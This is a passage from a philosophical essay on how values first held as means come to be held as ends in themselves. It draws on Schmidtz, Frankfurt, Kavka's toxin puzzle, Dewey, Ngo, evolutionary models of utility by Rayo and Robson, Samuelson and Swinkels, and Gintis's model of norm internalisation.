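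I think this reply defeats the claim that the two reasons cannot differ. But philosophy is not yet a terminal value for the student on the day she picks it. She expects her choice to give her one, and most of what turns philosophy into an end for her happens afterwards. Schmidtz accepts this about love, saying that people grow into a commitment step by step and not by an act of will. So whether Kate undergoes a conversion depends on her early years in medicine. If she entered medical school only to have a settled career and came to love surgery there, an instrumental value became terminal. If she loved surgery from the first lecture, she gained a terminal value she had never held as a means.

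Schmidtz thinks that the searches for a career, a spouse and a cause all belong to a wider search for things to live for. This maieutic end never quite goes away, because people can nearly always have more to live for. A sceptic could therefore say that Kate still practises surgery and loves her husband only to have something to live for. Schmidtz answers by supposing that her husband dies. If her devotion were only a means of having someone to live for, it would end when he died, and she would look for a replacement. But she can't do that, and because her devotion survives the loss of its supposed purpose, it passes the removal test. Schmidtz suggests that she let herself become so attached because a devotion that depended on its usefulness would have given her less to live for.

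### Why people need final ends

Schmidtz assumes that people want ends to pursue. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, argues that they need ends whose value to them is more than instrumental. He imagines someone who wants each thing only for the sake of another and never reaches something she wants for itself. She could keep very busy, but she would never have a full sense of achievement.

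Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, describes the familiar view that a means gets its value from being useful for a desirable end outside it. But he suggests that an end can also be useful because the work of pursuing it makes a life more meaningful. If he is right, it is useful to have ends that one does not hold for their usefulness. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's example of a person who could do enormous good by pressing a button. A life spent pressing it would be less meaningful than a life devoted to a smaller good that took complex and varied work. Similarly, people who build model ships want the finished ship to be beautiful, but they would lose interest if it took a moment to assemble.

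*The Paradox of the End* argues from this kind of case that we ought both to try and not to try to reach our ends, because if striving towards them is what makes our lives happy and meaningful, reaching them takes that happiness and meaning away. It treats the striving as the real end and what we strive for as a means. This seems too strong for Kate. She wants her patient to live, and if she wanted only an absorbing operation, she would have no reason to care how it turned out. Schmidtz says that people get happiness from achieving things they care about independently, and without that concern they would have nothing to be happy about in the achievement. So a final end is useful in this way only to someone who doesn't pursue it merely for its usefulness. Mill said something similar about virtue.

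Frankfurt thinks that people get their final ends from love, by which he means an involuntary concern for the existence and good of a particular thing. A person can love a child, a tradition or a moral ideal in this sense. Love need not be a response to any merit in its object. Parents, for example, see their children as valuable because they love them. Frankfurt therefore denies that reasoning produces love, though once someone loves a thing, she has reasons to act for its good.

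He also denies that someone who cared about nothing could work out what to care about, because she would have no way to tell which considerations mattered. Schmidtz partly agrees. He thinks people start with some ends they never chose, such as survival and being good at what they do, and use them to judge the ends they might adopt. But he compares these starting ends to a launching pad, which a rocket no longer needs after takeoff.

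His main example is survival. People start with a biological desire to survive, but he thinks this desire weakens unless they find something to survive for. That gives them a reason to look for such things. Once they find some, survival is useful for pursuing them. Each end in this circle has a justification, and survival, which people first wanted for no further reason, now has instrumental value as well.

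In his lectures, Frankfurt argues against one part of this circle. Bernard Williams had said that a person's projects give her a reason to go on living, and that without them it would be unclear why she should. Frankfurt replies that this describes people who are seriously depressed. Most people intend to go on living anyway, and look for worthwhile projects because they would prefer not to be bored. They love living, presumably as a result of natural selection, and need no reason for it. If so, survival does not need the support Schmidtz offers. Schmidtz can still explain why people look for things to live for, since he allows that a dislike of boredom could also start the search. But it is harder for him to show that no end has to be taken as given, and his argument is more convincing about Kate's career than about her wish to be alive.

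### Adopting an attitude because it pays

Suppose customers bought only from traders who value honesty for itself, and could tell them from traders who are honest only for business reasons. A trader who was honest only for business reasons would then have an excellent reason to value honesty for itself. But could she come to value it that way by deciding to?

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a similar difficulty with intentions. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

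The money is harder to win than it first looks. By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You know this now, so you expect not to drink it, and someone who expects that does not intend to drink. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because that is also a plan not to drink. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist or to arrange a penalty for not drinking, such as having to give away all your assets. All you can do is keep telling yourself that you will drink the toxin.

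Kavka explains this by treating an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and you have a good reason not to drink it. He concludes that intentions are only partly under the control of the will. He compares them to beliefs, which depend on evidence, so nobody can believe that it is raining just because someone has offered her money to believe it.

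The trader seems to face the same obstacle. The extra business gives her a reason to be someone who values honesty for itself, but it makes honesty look good to her only as something profitable, and she already valued it for that. Frankfurt would explain the obstacle differently, since he thinks love does not depend on reasons at all, but he also holds that nobody can start or stop loving something merely by deciding to. On either account, she cannot become sincerely honest right away just by deciding to.

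The trader may be able to do it over several years, however. Kavka's contract rules out every indirect method and sets a midnight deadline, but in ordinary life people can use such methods and take their time. Frankfurt allows that people can take steps that make love more likely to develop or last. Schmidtz thinks people shape their characters by repeated choices, and often come to find a pursuit worthwhile through habit and a need to make sense of what they have already chosen. He adds that this need is weaker when somebody else made the choice. The trader could spend time with scrupulous people, point out the faults in her own goods, and pay attention to what happens to people cheated by other traders. She would do these things for profit, but they might leave her with a concern for honesty that no longer depended on profit.

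They might also fail. Years of practice would probably not make anyone love the toxin, because it has no good qualities. Kate could more easily come to love surgery, because it cures people and suits her talents. She also likes playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, and Schmidtz thinks it could therefore never give her the sense of competence she gets from medicine. So a person can most easily cultivate a terminal value when the object already has something to appreciate. This makes honesty a better candidate than most things the trader might try to love for money.

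The trader's last afternoon before she closes her shop also resembles the toxin puzzle. She has already received everything a reputation for honesty could earn her, just as the man in the puzzle has already received his million, so giving the stranger full weight will earn her nothing more. If she had only been pretending to value honesty for itself, she would now stop, but if she has come to value it, she still has a reason to give full weight, while the man has no such reason to drink the toxin. Kavka mentions in passing that his puzzle would be easier for a strange person who takes pride in never breaking a promise to herself. She could promise herself to drink the toxin and intend to do it, and her pride would earn her the million because she would keep the promise even after the money had arrived.

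A person can gradually acquire a terminal value for instrumental reasons, but she can't make keeping it depend on those reasons. If a trader could drop her love of honesty whenever it became unprofitable, she wouldn't value honesty for its own sake, just as someone who plans to change her mind after midnight hasn't formed a real intention to act.

### Dewey on revising ends

John Dewey thought that people go on changing an end as they work out how to reach it, whereas Schmidtz has them settle on the end and then pursue it. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey says that ends begin as consequences people come across by accident. People threw things before they had targets, noticed what happened, liked some of the results, and began to aim at them. Then they made special targets because aiming made throwing more interesting. In this sense, Dewey says, the target is a means of improving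 the throwing. A sailor also uses the thought of a harbour to guide the ship, and arriving there begins another activity as much as it ends the voyage.

Dewey calls such an aim an "end-in-view", and denies that there are any fixed ends beyond it. His reason is partly moral, because he thinks people who treat one end as complete in itself, such as health or honesty, stop looking at what else their actions bring about. He compares them to someone who holds a finger close to his eye and concludes that it is bigger than the mountain it hides. He argues that even a lie that saved a man's soul would still damage good faith, as lies usually do.

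The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this revision with the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She first thinks of jumping over it, then of crossing on a log. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a fall would injure her badly. There may also be a hungry bear on the other side. She decides the lake isn't so attractive after all. Dewey thinks it would be irrational for her to fix the end first and consider only how to reach it, because she does not know what reaching the lake involves until she has worked out the means.

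This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that one of her terminal values has changed. She may want to be at the lake for its own sake as much as ever, and want even more to avoid a broken leg. If someone built a bridge and chased off the bear, she would presumably go. The encyclopedia's other example is closer to a conversion. A man usually buys cheap, durable suits and cares little about style. Now he needs a suit for job interviews, so he has to consider how a stylish one would look to an employer. Dewey thinks nobody can tell how much weight to give such qualities until he sees them combined in particular suits and thinks about their use. After doing this, the man comes to prize style more than before.

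Suppose someone dresses stylishly to get a job. If he still likes stylish clothes once he has the job and no longer needs to impress anyone, an instrumental value has become terminal. This happened because he looked carefully at clothes that might be useful and noticed qualities he liked, and not merely because he associated style with success, as Gay or Hartley would have said. The same thing can happen to someone who picks up a tool to use it and admires how finely balanced it is.

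Dewey's critics have objected that if everything is valuable only as a means, nothing explains why any means is worthwhile. He replies that no one can judge an end sensibly without considering what must be given up for it and what it leads to. But he also admits that judgement at some point reaches a "brute act of holding something dear". The woman at the ditch does not ask why she should mind being injured. She could ask that another day, and might even change her mind, but on that occasion she has to treat something as already mattering.

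This admission makes Dewey's view more plausible, and also less radical than his talk of "endless ends" suggests. At any time a person holds some things dear without further reasons, though she may revise any of them over her lifetime. This allows for terminal values and denies only that they are permanent. Critics also point out that a means can remain entirely separate from its end. A dentist's drill is no part of healthy teeth, and thinking carefully about treatment does not lead patients to value the drill for its own sake. Richardson (1994), who discusses Dewey, Aristotle and Sidgwick, agrees with Dewey that people can settle their final goals by reasoning, and considers how they might also do so together.

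### Ngo's analogy with genes

The researcher Richard Ngo has more recently proposed giving up the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals, at least as a basic description of how people's goals work. He compares it to sorting genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which are the payload that reproduction is meant to pass on. This sounds silly, but it would make some good predictions. The genes plants need to make chlorophyll hardly ever change, and other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. If we called the chlorophyll genes terminal, we would correctly expect the others to adapt to them.

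Ngo thinks that human goals are like genes, none of which is really terminal. Some genes evolved early and later ones came to depend on them, so evolution can seldom replace the early ones without breaking much else. Similarly, children start with a few vague values and develop strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become goals, which lead to further strategies. We could then describe a person's goals by saying which have power over the others and which are easiest to replace, without supposing that a few are inherently terminal.

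One reader objected to Ngo's comparison with genes. Selection favours a gene that spreads itself, even at the expense of other genes in the same organism, so each gene is in a sense its own payload. Evolution is not a further agent that values some genes and uses others. The objection is fair, but Ngo could drop the comparison and still be right about people.

A more serious objection is that instrumental goals depend on beliefs, as the wish for penicillin did. Someone who eats spinach only for her health will lose her reason to eat it if she learns that it isn't healthy, but someone who likes the taste of chocolate will still like it after learning that it is bad for her. The reader who gave these examples added that a false belief can make an instrumental goal mistaken, but not a terminal one. Ngo's description leaves out this difference, because how hard a goal is to replace does not determine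 whether new evidence about its consequences ought to change it.

Another reader pointed out that many people work at a job for years without growing to love it, and that people often love something the first time they try it, without any practical reason for trying it. If every successful strategy became a goal in its own right, the first group should be much smaller. The theories of association and fusion face the same problem. They can answer that the reward has to come soon and be closely tied to the activity, and that wages usually meet neither condition. But then more than long usefulness determines which means people come to want for their own sake.

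Ngo also thinks the process can be good, because people who develop their values in useful directions end up with richer values that satisfy their original goals and go beyond them. One respondent compared a person's goals to the staff of an organisation. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others. The organisation usually gets rid of staff who no longer help, but some become hard to dismiss, and occasionally they push out the founders. The respondent accepted that goals often develop this way but doubted that it was desirable. A small research charity might grow into a giant corporation devoted to profit, publicity and executive bonuses. If its founders could press a button to prevent this at no cost, the respondent thought they surely should.

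The founders probably should press a button that preserves their existing goals, but not everyone has their reasons for doing so. At fifteen, Kate wanted to acquire new goals, and pressing the button would have defeated that wish. New terminal values threaten a person's earlier ones when they compete for her time and loyalty and the earlier ones gave her no reason to want them. If she had a maieutic end, which is an end achieved by acquiring other ends, the new values are what she was hoping for. Ngo compares creating a goal to hiring an employee, who gains some influence but may be well worth having. His critic answers that it is better not to hire anyone if the founders can do the work directly. Sometimes they can't, and Mill's argument for loving virtue for its own sake describes such a case.

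Several respondents agreed with Ngo that goals can shift between instrumental and terminal, but did not think this made the distinction useless. One reader finds that when she keeps asking why she is doing something, she eventually reaches an answer she can't explain further, such as "because it's beautiful." She could replace many of her other goals with ones that serve the same purpose, but not that one. She also finds some pursuits, such as writing, partly instrumental and partly terminal.

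I think this is the right response, because the idea of a conversion makes no sense without the distinction between instrumental and terminal values. To say that the trader's honesty has become a terminal value is to say that her wish to be honest once depended entirely on its results and later did not. Her change does, however, count against the assumption that terminal values must come first in a person's life and stay fixed while everything else is arranged around them.

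Ngo's account of old, deeply entrenched genes describes how hard a value is to replace, and even an instrumental value can be very hard to replace. The trader's prices, her suppliers and her assistants' habits may all depend on fair weighing, so that switching to dishonest methods would ruin the business even if each fraud made money on its own. Her honesty would then be as entrenched as the chlorophyll genes, but still entirely instrumental. On her last afternoon, when the suppliers have gone and the assistants have found other jobs, nothing in the shop depends on her honesty any more.

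Ngo could reply that some things about the trader herself, such as her self-image, still depend on her fairness. But a false memory of having been fair would protect her self-image just as well, and she may not want a false memory.

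## How natural selection makes creatures want useful things for their own sake

People have some ends before they deliberate about anything. Nobody chooses to enjoy eating when hungry, for example, the way Kate chose surgery. Schmidtz's launching pad and Frankfurt's love of living both depend on such ends. So do Gay's and Hartley's accounts, since a child who took no pleasure in sweets would have nothing to associate with coins. These ends seem to have been terminal from the start. But most of them are also useful, and it would be a strange coincidence if that had nothing to do with why people have them.

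A baby feeds because she is hungry and milk tastes good. Biologists call this a proximate explanation, because it describes what is happening in the baby. An ultimate explanation describes how babies came to be this way. Those who fed eagerly were more likely to survive and have children who inherited their appetite. Both explanations can be true, but only the proximate one describes what the baby wants. She doesn't feed in order to reproduce. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a paper on reward in natural and artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction between evolution, which optimises only reproductive fitness, and the organisms it produces, which have to balance many objectives.

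### Why creatures want more than offspring

People want food, warmth, prestige and a pleasant view for their own sake, and they often have fewer children than they could so as to have more of other things. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why organisms have so many objectives, since selection that rewards only reproduction might be expected to produce creatures that want only offspring. Such a creature would value food only for its results, as the man with the sick sister valued penicillin.

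Rayo and Robson's explanation is that the evolutionary past contains information the living individual lacks, and vice versa. Fatty food was a vital source of energy for generations, and it would be wasteful for each person to establish this for herself. But a hunter can't learn from her ancestors' experience where the deer are this morning. Economists study a similar situation called the principal-agent problem, in which the owner of a firm designs a contract for a manager who knows more about its daily business. Here the principal is "Nature" and the agent is the individual, and Nature designs the individual's desires instead of a contract. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that this is a metaphor for a long process of trial and error, in which the people whose inherited desires best promoted their fitness came to dominate the population.

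In the model, Nature observes a signal s, which reflects what has stayed constant over evolutionary time. The individual observes a signal t about local conditions and then chooses an action x. Her fitness y, the number of her offspring adjusted for their quality, depends on x and on the true state of the world σ, which neither Nature nor the individual observes directly.

If the individual knew s as well as t, she would need no desire except for fitness itself (U = y), and she could work out the rest. But people are born ignorant of much that matters to their fitness. For example, nobody is born knowing that her children will do better if her immune system and her mate's are compatible, though mates with compatible immune systems apparently smell good to each other. Nature could also do without such desires by building in the right response to every possible t, which would make the individual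 an automaton. Rayo and Robson think an animal that can draw its own conclusions is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions, which leaves desire as the way to pass on s.

### A worked example

Suppose that x is how much fatty food a creature eats, and σ is the amount that would be best for its fitness. In Rayo and Robson's simplest case, fitness falls with the square of the error:

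y = −(x − σ)².

Fitness is zero at best, and eating two units too much or too little costs four. Each signal equals σ plus a random error, with variance v_s for Nature's signal and v_t for the creature's. The precision of a signal is one divided by its variance, and λ is Nature's share of the total precision:

λ = (1/v_s) / (1/v_s + 1/v_t).

Someone who had both signals and nothing else to go on would estimate σ as the weighted average λs + (1 − λ)t, and would do best to eat that amount. The creature has only t. If it cared only about fitness, it would eat t. Rayo and Robson show that it will eat the better amount if its utility function is

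U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

The extra term is a taste for eating close to s. Given t alone, the creature expects fitness of −(x − t)² − v_t, so its expected utility is

−(x − t)² − v_t − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to x to zero, which gives (x − t) + [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s) = 0. Multiplying by (1 − λ) and rearranging gives

x = λs + (1 − λ)t.

The creature therefore eats exactly what it would have eaten if it had known s and wanted only fitness.

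Let λ = 0.8, s = 10 and t = 5. The weight on the taste is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the creature eats 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. A creature that cared only about fitness would eat 5. Since the best estimate from both signals is 9, eating 5 would yield 16 fewer units of fitness on average than eating 9. The following table shows how the creature with the taste would itself score three amounts, leaving out v_t because it is the same for all three.

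| Amount eaten | Expected fitness, judging from t alone | Taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 9 | −16 | −4 | −20 |
| 10 | −25 | 0 | −25 |

As far as the creature can tell, eating 9 units of food is worse for its fitness than eating 5. It eats 9 anyway, so it can't be eating the last four for the sake of fitness. This amounts to passing the removal test, because the creature wants the extra food even though it believes the food won't help its fitness.

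The strength of the taste depends on λ. If Nature's signal were worthless, λ would be 0 and the taste would vanish. As λ approaches 1, the amount the creature eats approaches 10, whatever it observes. Rayo and Robson call 1 − λ the individual's autonomy. Here it is 0.2, so a one-unit rise in t raises the amount eaten by only a fifth of a unit. They illustrate the difference with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. Hikers can safely rely on an inherited fear of bears because they rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave that decision to their judgement.

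The division in U between wanting fitness and wanting food depends partly on how the formula is written. Fitness itself depends on how much the creature eats, so one could rewrite U in terms of x and σ without mentioning fitness. Rayo and Robson do prove that U = y will almost never produce the best choices when the individual doesn't know s. The model is therefore good evidence that creatures in this position will want something besides fitness, but it doesn't settle exactly what they want for its own sake.

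### What happens when the world changes

Suppose the available food becomes much richer, so the best amount is now 5. The creature's own signal is right, but its taste still reflects its ancestors' conditions, so s is still 10. It goes on eating 9 and so loses 16 units of fitness.

The creature would still eat 9 even if it became certain that 5 was best. Certainty would reduce v_t to zero, but v_t has no effect on which amount scores highest. Unlike the wish for penicillin, the creature's taste doesn't depend on its beliefs, even though the taste exists only because of what food did for its ancestors.

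Selection can still change the taste over generations, and in some species this happens quickly. *Are Drosophila preferences for yeasts stable or contextual?* describes an experiment in which researchers selected fruit flies for attraction to a yeast their ancestors had not much liked. Within six months the selected lines were attracted to it, while the preferences of unselected lines had not changed. People have had far fewer generations than that to adjust to supermarkets.

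Rayo and Robson's example of a changed world is the demographic transition, in which incomes rose but fertility fell. People could have used the extra income to raise more children, but they spent much of it on other things, as one would expect if they wanted those things for their own sake. But Rayo and Robson give no figures, and their measure of fitness allows for the quality of offspring as well as their number. Two children with many advantages might, in principle, count for as much as five with few, so falling birth rates don't by themselves show that parents are sacrificing fitness.

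Contraception, which Rayo and Robson mention only in passing, is better evidence. Couples who use it want sex even though they have good reason to believe it will not lead to a child. Most people would accept without an economic model that this desire is not a desire for offspring, but the example shows that a desire can persist even when people deliberately prevent the effect that explains why it exists.

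### Tastes as corrections for bad judgement

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives another reason why creatures don't care only about offspring. They have too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, adopts whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 4/9, and the options tie with probability 4/9, so she ends up with A only two-thirds of the time.

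Someone born with a preference for A always chooses correctly and can expect 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for the experimenter once the trial is over. This small difference compounds. If the two types began in equal numbers and kept growing at these rates, then after twenty generations those born with the preference would outnumber the experimenters by about four to one. A person eats thousands of meals and can learn a lot about which ones she enjoys, but she could never learn from her own few children which meals were best for reproduction.

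An earlier model, from Samuelson and Swinkels's *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), allows individuals to have information about everything that matters but interpret it badly. In the model, a creature can either take an option, such as eating, or leave it. Each choice gives it some chance of surviving to reproduce, and success has a utility of 1. Eating needs no utility of its own if the creature judges these chances correctly, or at least does so whenever it thinks they are equal. Otherwise, the best utility to attach to eating is one that corrects the creature's mistakes in close cases.

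Suppose that the true advantage of eating is 0.1 plus half of the advantage that the creature perceives. When the creature perceives no advantage, eating still raises its chance of success by 0.1. Eating stops being worthwhile when the creature thinks it would lower that chance by 0.2. The best bonus is 0.2, because it makes the creature indifferent at that point. If the true advantage were instead 0.1 plus a tenth of the perceived advantage, the best bonus would be 1, as much as success itself, and no perceived risk could put the creature off. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the urge to blink is like this. People can resist it for a few seconds at most, and they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that they should stop blinking.

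On this account, a thing can be very useful without creatures wanting it for its own sake. Courtship is useful, but an animal that enjoys sex and understands how to get it can treat courtship as a means, and needs no separate taste for it. A separate taste is valuable where the animal would otherwise misjudge what is good for it. In a later version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2013) write that the best strength for a desire depends on both the significance of a thing and how ignorant the individual is of that significance.

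Samuelson and Swinkels use fear as an example. They imagine a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where each visit carries a one in a thousand chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it will never touch it again. People who cross the swamp get no such warning before a fatal bite. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of the mushroom, and it is more useful still if it persists when someone says the swamp is safe. Many people do remain afraid of a snake after learning it is harmless.

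Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, call this account "Gap Theory", because desire fills the gap between what an action does for fitness and what the individual predicts it will do. They accept the theory but accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of inferring from it that the strength of a desire is unrelated to the usefulness of its object. That would be a mistake, since animals might systematically underestimate the most useful things. But the accusation seems unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels, who say that actions with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility and expect powerful urges to flee dangerous animals.

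Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much easier for evolution to give a creature useful tastes than to improve its judgement through inborn knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste works best, however complicated the chemistry behind it. Evolution would have to search vastly more possibilities to find a structure that gave an animal inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health. Even our current, rudimentary understanding of nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and Samuelson and Swinkels suspect that it would guide people less well than their tastes do.

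Besides producing inborn knowledge and tastes, selection can make some lessons easier to learn than others. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* describes the Garcia effect, in which rats easily connect stomach illness with something they tasted earlier but not with a light or a sound. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, Dunlap and Stephens produced such a bias in the laboratory. They paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of fruit flies, and found that the past reliability of an association affected what the flies' descendants could learn.

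Rayo and Robson consider a similar case. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they quickly learn it by watching another monkey react fearfully, and they are much harder to teach to fear flowers. Rayo and Robson fit this into their model by letting one individual's utility depend on what another does. The rats are harder to fit in, because selection seems to have shaped which events they connect as well as what they want. The claim that natural selection can pass on information only by shaping desire is therefore too strong, although the rat still does not know why tastes are better clues to poison than lights are.

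*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes inherited tastes as "vicarious selectors". Donald T. Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, gave them this name because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks that an organism's selectors form a hierarchy, in which different selectors deal with different problems over different periods of time, and that they never add up to a single utility function.

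Heylighen's view contradicts that of Rayo and Robson, whose creature trades fitness against taste at a fixed rate. Heylighen is probably more realistic about how animals handle conflicts between, say, hunger and fear. But in both accounts, bitterness is enough to make the animal reject the berry, even if it knows nothing about poison.

### Whether this is a conversion

According to Elżanowski's *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2024), values appeared with the first self-replicating organisms, for which anything that helped replication had a positive biological value. Much later, some animals began to have experiences that matched these values, so that injury became painful and food pleasant. Selection produced pleasures because they led animals to do what increased their fitness, but to the animal a pleasure is an end in itself. Elżanowski calls this transformation of a means into an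 end "ontification". Adult mammals and birds sometimes play with no clear benefit to their fitness, and people pursue pleasures that reduce theirs.

An obvious objection is that nobody ever valued these useful things as means. Genes have no values and, as one of Ngo's readers pointed out, neither does natural selection. An instrumental value depends on an expectation, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar presumably expects nothing. Elżanowski himself says that most organisms contain no valuing agent and that only observers like us can recognise their biological values.

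The models can obscure this because a utility function can fit a creature's behaviour equally well whether or not the creature values anything. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that moths seem to have a utility for flying towards light. Mathematically, this is no different from a person's utility for food. But if Elżanowski is right that insects have no subjective point of view, the moth's utility describes how it moves without implying that it wants anything.

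Talk of Nature choosing our desires creates a similar illusion, that there was once a chooser who valued food as a means. Economists often suppose that an agent compares all the available options and takes the best. In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) points out that selection works by small improvements to existing traits, and so may never reach the best one. Samuelson and Swinkels can answer this objection, because in their model a creature that likes steak slightly too little can evolve towards the best taste in small steps. The mathematics of choice may then correctly predict where selection will end up, but that doesn't imply that anything made a choice.

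Animals probably wanted food for its own sake well before any of them saw it as useful, which would mean that the desire didn't begin as an instrumental value even in our distant ancestors. Korb and Brumley suggest that feelings drove animals to act long before any animal could predict the consequences of its actions, since feelings are quick and don't require memory or learning. They admit this is speculative. Elżanowski's history also puts pleasure and pain before reasoning about cause and effect.

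Korb and Brumley's simulations suggest why the older desires would survive this change. Their simulated agents chose between two actions using an inherited taste for one of them and inherited estimates of each one's chance of leading to reproduction. At first, the agents underestimated the action they could evolve a taste for. When tastes and estimates both evolved from the start, the average taste for that action reached 0.63. It reached 0.84 when the estimates began to evolve only after 150 of the 501 steps, and 0.88 when they never evolved. So once a strong taste had developed, evolving better predictions did little to displace it. This makes sense because the agents act on the sum of the taste and the difference between the estimates. As long as that sum favours the better action, an agent with an unnecessary taste does as well as one without it. The simulation doesn't show that feelings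 came first, because Korb and Brumley set the order themselves.

The inherited taste for food is therefore not a conversion. The honesty of the trader's grandson was not one either, but it came closer, because his grandmother had valued honesty as a means and could have told him what it was for. No creature need ever have valued food as a means to having descendants. A terminal value's usefulness can explain why creatures evolved to have it, even though that usefulness was never anyone's reason for having it. Whether such an origin should make people trust the value less is a separate question.

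Elżanowski can still call the process a change from means to end if he is talking about functions. The function of hunger is to keep animals alive, as the function of the heart is to pump blood, and hungry animals pursue food as an end. But the effect that explains hunger is different from the object a hungry animal wants, so both facts can be true at the same time. In a conversion, one state replaces another, whereas hunger kept its function when animals began to want food.

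People can come to want a food for its own sake after first eating it for another reason, and selection influences which foods these are likely to be. Someone who starts eating oily fish because her doctor recommends it may come to love it, but she would probably never come to love cod liver oil, however much good it did her. Hartley explained acquired desires by which things happened to occur together in a person's life, and the Garcia effect shows that animals learn some of these associations more easily than others. Selection gave the fish-eater the capacity to enjoy the fish, and it may likewise have given people a readiness to adopt the norms of those around them.

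## How social norms come to be followed for their own sake

Suppose the trader takes on an apprentice in a town that fines anyone who gives short weight. At first the apprentice fills the scoop to the line because he fears the fine and his neighbours' contempt. A few years later, he would feel guilty about giving short weight even if nobody could find out. Fair weighing has become an internalised norm for him, a social rule that a person follows partly from inner motives such as guilt or conviction, not only from fear of sanctions.

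An internalised norm need not be a terminal value. An apprentice may deal fairly only to avoid guilt, not because he values fairness for itself. Researchers who study norms seldom separate these motives, because both lead people to follow a rule when nobody is watching.

The economist Herbert Gintis (2011), in *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, describes how children acquire most of their norms from adults, through years of personal contact that mixes affection with authority. A child who is learning to hunt or to recognise edible plants gains nothing from her lessons at first, so she works for her teachers' approval and to avoid their anger. Gintis suggests that children who responded strongly to such rewards and sanctions learned more and later had more children, who inherited the same responsiveness. This responsiveness also made them open to moral rules. Hartley's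 account of praise and blame would explain how a teacher's disapproval of an act becomes the child's own discomfort at the thought of it.

It isn't obvious why this openness is an advantage, since a person who obeyed rules only when doing so benefited them would seem to do better than someone who always obeyed them.

### A gene for internalising norms

Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, argues that inborn tastes have changed too slowly to keep up with human ways of life. Someone with no taste for cleanliness or steady work could imitate a neighbour who has these habits, but she doesn't want to. If her parents can teach her to value the habits for their own sake, she gets the benefits without having to know what they are.

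Gintis builds a model around a single gene that comes in two versions. People with at least one copy of the first version can internalise norms, and people with two copies of the second cannot. The ability carries a fitness cost u, because it presumably needs some costly machinery in the brain. There is also a useful norm, such as good hygiene, that raises its holder's fitness by t. Somebody with neither the ability nor the norm has a fitness of 1, and somebody with both has a fitness of

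(1 − u)(1 + t),

which Gintis assumes is greater than 1. Children inherit the gene in the usual way. If they can internalise norms, they are equally likely to take after either parent, and some who miss the norm at home pick it up from the rest of society.

Once everyone has the ability and the norm, the population stays that way. Gintis shows this for small disturbances in a simplified version of the equations, and his simulations of the full model never found an exception. But a population in which nobody internalises norms can also be stable. A few newcomers with the ability and the norm are sure to spread through it only if

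(1 − u)(1 + t) > 2.

If u is 0.05, the norm would have to more than double its holder's fitness. The threshold is so high because a rare internaliser will almost certainly have children with somebody who has neither the ability nor the norm. Each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the ability, and a child who inherits it has a one-in-two chance of learning the norm, so on average only a quarter of the children get both. In a constant population, each couple has two surviving children on average, so without the norm's benefits each internaliser would leave only half a successor, and those benefits have to make up the rest.

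Internalisers can spread more easily if they tend to have children with each other, if parents pass on the norm more than half the time, or if the ability to internalise norms is useful for something else. Gintis thinks it plausible that some combination of these conditions held. Still, the model better explains why the ability lasts than how it began.

### How costly norms hitchhike on useful ones

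The useful norm benefits the person who holds it, so it doesn't explain why people internalise norms that disadvantage them. Gintis therefore adds an altruistic norm, which benefits the group but lowers its holder's fitness by a fraction s. People learn it in the same way as the useful norm, through the same gene.

Whether the altruistic norm lasts depends on how hard society works to spread it. Suppose nearly everyone holds it. People without it have more surviving children, by a factor of 1/(1 − s). But teachers, priests and neighbours convert a fraction γ of the children who did not learn it at home. From one generation to the next, the share of people without the norm is therefore multiplied by

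(1 − γ)/(1 − s).

This factor is less than 1, and the holdouts' share shrinks, whenever s is less than γ. If following the norm reduces fitness by 5 per cent and society converts 30 per cent of the holdouts, the factor is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so their share falls by roughly a quarter each generation.

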